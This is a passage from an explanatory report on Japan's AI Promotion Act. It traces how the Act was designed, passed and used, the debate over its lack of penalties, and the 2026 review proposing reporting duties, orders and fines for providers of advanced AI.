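Even a narrow rule would have to define which developers it covered. Like the Team, the study group's members doubted that scale alone was enough to identify them, and they left the question for further study. In the consultation, Salesforce suggested keeping computation as one important factor among several.

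A stronger reason for waiting was that the government did not yet know enough about how companies were developing and using AI to decide where restrictions were necessary, so the members wanted it to investigate first. Investigating first makes sense, and a law without penalties is quicker to design. The members also thought that writing a responsibility into law could influence companies even without a penalty. The weakness is that the government would depend on companies' cooperation to find out which ones were not cooperating, and companies with more to hide would have less reason to answer.

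The public's support for action was clearer than its support for this particular choice. In a survey of 17 countries that the members cited, 13 per cent of Japanese respondents thought current rules and laws made AI safe to use, the lowest share of any country, and about 77 per cent thought AI needed regulation. The members also noted that only 9.1 per cent of people in Japan used generative AI, compared with 46.3 per cent in the United States. They hoped greater trust would raise Japan's figure, but a law that mainly organises the government may build less trust than the binding rules many respondents seemed to want.

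Events in the United States weakened the case for legal duties on large developers. On 20 January 2025 Donald Trump revoked the executive order containing the American reporting requirement, and three days later he ordered officials to review the measures taken under it. Microsoft pointed out the change in the consultation, and the secretariat updated the text. By then the Team's argument that both the EU and the United States placed legal duties on the largest developers was out of date. But these events did not decide the matter, because the December draft had already left out such duties while the American requirement was still in force.

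### The risk with no law

The members matched 14 kinds of risk with the laws that apply to them. Half of their table appears here in shortened form:

| Risk | Example | Main laws listed |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunctioning products | A self-driving car endangers people | Road vehicle, medical device and product liability laws |
| Deepfakes | Sexual images made without consent, or fraud with a cloned voice | Civil Code, Penal Code, child pornography law, online platform law |
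| Bias | Unsuitable AI decisions on hiring or staff evaluation | Labour, privacy and anti-discrimination laws |
| Cyberattacks | Someone writes a virus with generative AI | Penal Code, unauthorised access law |
| False output | AI misleads a user with invented information | Civil Code |
| Harmful interaction with AI | A person absorbed in conversations with AI dies by suicide | Basic Act on Suicide Countermeasures |
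| Loss of control of AGI | People cannot control AGI, causing social disorder | None |

The table lists laws that are relevant to each risk but does not show that they are adequate. For example, the suicide row also had "none" in the December draft, until an individual suggested adding the Basic Act. That Act is a framework for public policy on suicide prevention, and listing it gave chatbot makers no new duty.

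JEITA agreed that the government should start from existing law. Based on the two gaps in the draft, it added that if officials considered a new statute, they should concentrate on the risks for which the table listed no law. The secretariat noted the comment for future reference.

The members said little more about AGI than the Team's single sentence about loss of control in May. They wrote that some people expect AGI to arrive, but proposed nothing to fill the "none" in the table. Their argument for relying on existing law cannot apply where they found no such law. The investigations they recommended would begin after a serious problem had occurred or when one seemed likely, so they would help only if officials noticed the danger in time.

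## What became law and how it has been used (2025 and 2026)

The government submitted its bill to parliament just over three weeks after the interim report of 4 February 2025. It could move quickly because officials had begun drafting before the report came out. In January the Cabinet Office wrote an article-by-article explanation, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（仮称）* (2025), for the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, which checks government bills before the Cabinet approves them. The Cabinet Office's answers to reviewers' comments on the wording, *ご指摘事項とその対応について* (2025), are dated 20 January, three days before the public consultation closed. Officials were therefore settling the text of individual articles while people were still commenting on whether Japan needed such a law.

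The reviewers asked why the draft said that businesses "must" cooperate with government measures. Officials replied that improper uses of AI can encourage crime and leaks of personal information, and that businesses expecting to profit from AI can therefore bear some responsibility for helping the government keep its use proper. The word stayed in. The reviewers also pointed out that Japan could not decide alone to play a "leading role" in international cooperation, and the drafters changed the text so that Japan would only "endeavour" to do so.

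### Passage through parliament

The Cabinet approved the bill and submitted it on 28 February, according to *日本のAI法制* (Saito, Namba and Sano, 2026), a review of the Act from the law firm One Asia Lawyers. The House of Representatives debated it on 8 April and passed it later that month. The House of Councillors passed it on 28 May. Tuoi Tre News' *Japan enacts bill on AI development, risks* (2025) reported that the ruling bloc had support from opposition parties, including the Constitutional Democratic Party and Nippon Ishin no Kai. Most of the AI Promotion Act took effect on 4 June. The chapters on the basic plan and the AI Strategy Headquarters followed on 1 September, according to the Cabinet Office's overview of the Act (2025).

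In the April debate, the minister in charge said the Act would cover businesses outside Japan that deal with Japanese companies or the public, for example by offering AI in Japanese. The Act has no clause on whether it applies abroad, so this reading rests largely on the minister's answer. It also leaves open how officials could make an overseas company comply.

A committee in each house attached a supplementary resolution, which is a list of requests without legal force. The upper house committee's *附帯決議* (2025) has 20 points. The members asked officials who investigate companies to protect trade secrets and avoid excessive burdens. They also asked the government to work out effective measures for foreign companies and for businesses that ignore its advice. They wanted the government to consider regulation if new risks appeared that existing laws and guidelines could not handle, with stricter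 rules for greater risks. They also called for strict enforcement against deepfake pornography, especially images of children, and for research on alignment (making AI act in line with human values and goals).

The request about uncooperative businesses shows that legislators had noticed the main gap in the bill before they passed it.

### From recommendations to articles

Each main recommendation of the interim report has a counterpart in the 28-article Act. The wording below follows the English text in Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025).

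| Recommendation | Article | What the Act provides |
|---|---|---|
| A central body for AI policy | 19–28 | An AI Strategy Headquarters made up of the whole Cabinet, with the prime minister as chair |
| A national strategy | 18 | A basic plan, which the Headquarters drafts and the Cabinet adopts |
| Guidelines for companies | 13 | Government guidelines in line with international norms |
| Cooperation from companies | 7 | Businesses "must cooperate" with national and local government measures |
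| Investigation and advice | 16 | The government studies AI trends, analyses cases of harm to people's rights, and gives guidance, advice and information |
| Further study of the rules | Supplementary 2 | The government reviews the Act and takes any measures it finds necessary |

In their January answers, officials explained that "norms" in Article 13 included the Hiroshima AI Process's guiding principles and code of conduct, even though neither is legally binding and the article does not mention the process. The term can also cover standards that Japan helps write later and treaties on subjects such as intellectual property.

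Article 7 is the only article that matters much to most companies. Under it, businesses should try to make active use of AI and must cooperate with the government, while universities and the public need only "endeavour" to cooperate. The article treats developers, providers and businesses that use AI at work as one category, so the developer of a large foundation model has the same duty as a start-up whose model sorts emails. The grid in the May 2024 paper had placed those two in separate categories.

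The Act is also narrower than the interim report in one respect. The Council and the study group wanted the government to investigate when AI had violated people's rights or seemed likely to violate them. Article 16 mentions only cases where rights "are infringed" through a wrongful purpose or an inappropriate method. Its provision for "other research and studies" could cover a danger that has not yet caused harm, but a company could argue that this wording does not oblige it to report on such a danger.

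The review clause sets no date, although a member of the study group had suggested copying the three-year rule from the personal information law.

### What happens when AI harms people

Suppose an image generator lets people make sexual pictures of a real person without consent. Under the Act, the case would go roughly as follows:

1. Officials learn of it from victims, the press, another ministry or the company. The company has no duty under the Act to report it.
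2. The government analyses the case under Article 16 and asks the company for information, which Article 7 obliges it to provide as part of its duty to cooperate.
3. The government considers countermeasures and gives the company guidance or advice. It can also warn the public, as Kyodo News' *Japan's 1st law to promote safe AI use, development enacted* (2025) noted.
4. If the company refuses to cooperate, officials can advise it again. Saito and colleagues cite press reports that the government was also considering publishing the names of companies in some cases.

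The AI Promotion Act contains no penalties, and officials cannot use it to fine a company, order it to change or withdraw a product, or search its offices. Stronger action requires another law. For example, the police might charge the person who made the pictures, or a victim might sue.

### The argument over penalties

Critics doubted that such a law could restrain foreign developers or prevent severe harm. In *AI技術をめぐる日本の科学技術法政策の動向と本質的課題* (2025), a paper for a conference on research policy, Keita Nakayama of Waseda University accepted that leaving out penalties could protect Japan's competitiveness. But Nakayama argued that companies might hold back from new projects because the Act does not make clear what is lawful or what precautions they should take. Nakayama also objected that the Act does not settle who is liable when an AI product injures someone, and warned that ministries might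 fail to coordinate.

The complaint about legality is only partly fair. The Act prohibits nothing, so a company must look to other statutes to learn what is illegal. The Act does leave unclear how far a business must go to "cooperate". In April 2026, the economy ministry published guidance on how existing civil liability law applies to AI. It distinguishes AI that assists a person's judgement from AI that people rely on or that replaces their judgement. The guidance helps companies write contracts, but it interprets the law without changing it.

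Defenders of the Act considered its lack of penalties a strength. In the September 2025 slides *AIの現状と課題*, Shoji Watanabe wrote that the Act's merits include avoiding over-regulation, adapting to new technology and respecting companies' voluntary efforts. Watanabe also thought Japanese law and the EU's AI Act treated high-risk uses similarly in many ways. That is plausible for medical devices and vehicles, but much less so for general-purpose models, whose developers had legal duties in the EU and none in Japan.

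The same slides describe South Korea's AI law, which its parliament passed in December 2024. Foreign AI businesses covered by the law must appoint a representative in the country, and companies must hand over materials for government investigations. Companies that break either rule can be fined up to 30 million won. The law also promotes the AI industry, which shows that a government can do so and still penalise companies that withhold information from it.

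Saito and colleagues give different reasons why a duty without penalties still carries weight. Article 16 states that the government "is to" give guidance, so officials are expected to act, and a company that ignores them may damage its reputation. The review clause also means that stricter rules could follow, and Saito and colleagues see the Act as a starting point for future regulation. Nakayama also considers it significant that officials now have a statutory basis for action, and expects the Act to influence the laws for individual industries.

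These arguments are strongest for companies that depend on the goodwill of Japanese customers or officials. They also hold only if businesses take the possibility of later regulation seriously.

### The guidelines and the basic plan

The Headquarters' new expert panel, chaired by Yutaka Matsuo, first met on 19 September 2025. The panel's minutes (2025) show that all eight original members of the AI Strategy Council attended. Other attendees included Akiko Murakami of Japan AISI and Ren Ito, a co-founder of the AI company Sakana AI. Many of the people advising on how to use the Act had therefore helped design it.

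On 19 December the Headquarters adopted the guidelines that Article 13 requires. They set out ten considerations, including safety, fairness and transparency, and ask research bodies and businesses to do five things in particular:

- manage risks throughout an AI system's life, with senior managers involved
- explain where training data comes from, within reasonable limits, and tell users what the system can and cannot do
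- assess and reduce the risk of criminal misuse, and develop ways to identify AI-generated content
- plan how to restore services after a failure
- keep talking to the owners of data about its use, and consider ways to share profits with them

The points on training data and profits address some requests that individuals and publishers made in the consultation. But none of the five points is binding, and each organisation decides how to apply the guidelines. The older AI Guidelines for Business give more practical detail. The two ministries behind that document updated it in March 2026 to cover AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, and AI in robots and other machines.

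The Cabinet adopted the first basic plan on 23 December 2025. It repeated the aim of making Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI, and divided the work into using AI, building it, making it trustworthy and adapting society to it. On 19 December, Sanae Takaichi, by then prime minister, had already told the minister in charge to add investment targets, reforms to the rules, training and a data strategy by the following summer, according to the Cabinet Office's *人工知能基本計画の改定に向けて* (2026).

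By June 2026, concern about AI-assisted cyberattacks had given the government another reason to revise the plan. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* (2026) reported that the draft revision warned of a growing risk of such attacks, with models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind. The public had less than a week to comment on the draft. In *人工知能基本計画（素案）に関する意見*, the Japan Association of New Economy (2026) asked for about a month and complained that the consultation on the guidelines had been similarly rushed.

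The Cabinet adopted the second plan on 14 July and intended to revise it every year for the time being. It promised to use Article 16 more quickly and to keep reviewing the rules on AI, including the Act itself. Parliament was still loosening other restrictions. On 10 July it made personal data easier to use for AI development and added safeguards against misuse, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan eases privacy rules to boost AI development* (2026).

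### Refusals and the 2026 review

The review of the Act started in October 2026, thirteen months after the Act took full effect. A working group under the expert panel first met on 28 October. George Shishido, a law professor who had spoken to the study group in 2024, chaired the seven-member group. Its members included Keiji Tonomura and Jun Okada, who had helped draft the "Basic Law" of February 2024, which included duties for frontier developers.

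The minutes of that meeting give members' views without names. As 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026) reported, one member thought voluntary information-gathering under Article 16 worked in some cases but not others, and that it might be time to require some disclosure by law. Members also asked whether the government could demand a report when harm was only likely. They pointed out that sector laws mostly deal with the use of AI and do not cover model development and testing. Others warned against bringing every AI risk under one statute, and worried that companies would be overcautious if they could not tell whether the rules covered them.

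By 18 November the working group had an outline with evidence on the dispute over voluntary cooperation. The government had carried out investigations under Article 16, and some businesses had refused to cooperate. According to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (2026), the outline did not name the businesses or describe the investigations, so it is impossible to tell how many refused, whether they were foreign, or how serious the cases were. Still, even a few refusals undermine the assumption that a legal duty without penalties is enough to get answers.

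### The proposed amendment

On 11 November the Cabinet Office showed the working group a new grid. It divided AI by whether its performance was above a certain level, and risks by whether they belonged to a specific group. There was a strong need for binding law only where high-performance AI posed specific risks, and existing statutes and guidelines would cover everything else. In May 2024 the AI Strategy Team had reached a similar conclusion about where a new statute might be useful.

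The specific risks are the use of AI for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and unexpected AI behaviour that seriously disrupts society. The interim report's table had listed no law covering loss of control of advanced AI, so the amendment would begin to fill that gap.

The outline of 18 November proposed five changes to the law:

- a duty to take measures against these risks
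- a duty to report serious harm, and a government power to demand reports
- powers to recommend and then order safety measures
- penalties for breaking an order or a reporting duty
- a larger role for Japan AISI

The working group called the penalties "indirect". A provider that neglected safety would face punishment only if it then defied a demand or instruction from the government. This answers the old worry that legal duties would discourage lawful projects, since a company would normally get a chance to correct a problem. But officials must find the problem before they can give an order, and for the gravest risks that may be too late. At the first meeting, members had raised emergency orders and direct penalties as possible alternatives.

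The duties would fall on those who offer AI as a service, including foreign companies whose AI has a certain level of use in Japan. A company that builds another firm's AI into its own product would generally not have the same duties, because the working group thought the original provider was better placed to act. This division works less well when the provider cannot control its model, as with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Members had already asked what to do when nobody knows who developed an open-weight model.

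Six companies gave the working group their views on 11 November. Anthropic's Japanese branch argued that voluntary action was "insufficient" and supported clear rules limited to frontier developers, including reports on serious incidents and a risk report every six months. Google wanted no duties before release, and incident reports only for cases such as those that had caused serious harm in Japan. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, asked for trade secret protection and rules that worked equally well against foreign providers, warning that the burden would otherwise fall on domestic companies. NTT, Sakana AI and OpenAI's Japanese branch also took part.

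The scope remained open, and the outline set no threshold for training computation. California and some other American states set theirs at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. Some working group members expected the computation needed for a given level of performance to fall, and wanted to measure what models can do as well.

On 27 November the government's AI strategy panel presented the outline of a draft bill that would strengthen the state's powers and add penalties. Jiji Press' *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) reported that the bill would require providers of advanced AI to take measures against cyberattacks, apparently with OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. IT之家's *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026) relayed a Kyodo report that companies would also have to report serious incidents and that the government wanted to address AI running out of control.

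According to *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026), the proposed penalties include fines of up to 100 million yen for disobeying government orders and up to a year in prison for individuals. Officials could also inspect companies with inadequate safety measures. The maximum fine, about $628,000, is below the $1 million available under the American state laws and far below the EU's maximum for general-purpose models, 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros. Even Japan's maximum fine would cost the largest developers little. Inspections might have more effect, but only on companies whose premises Japanese officials can enter.

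On 24 November, a separate government panel began considering who is liable when an AI agent makes a contract, for example by placing an order that exceeds the user's budget. The panel planned to settle its basic approach by the end of the year. The amendment to the AI Promotion Act had no such deadline. The government wanted to finish the bill early and submit it to parliament, but at the end of November it was still working from the outline, and the Act still had no penalties.
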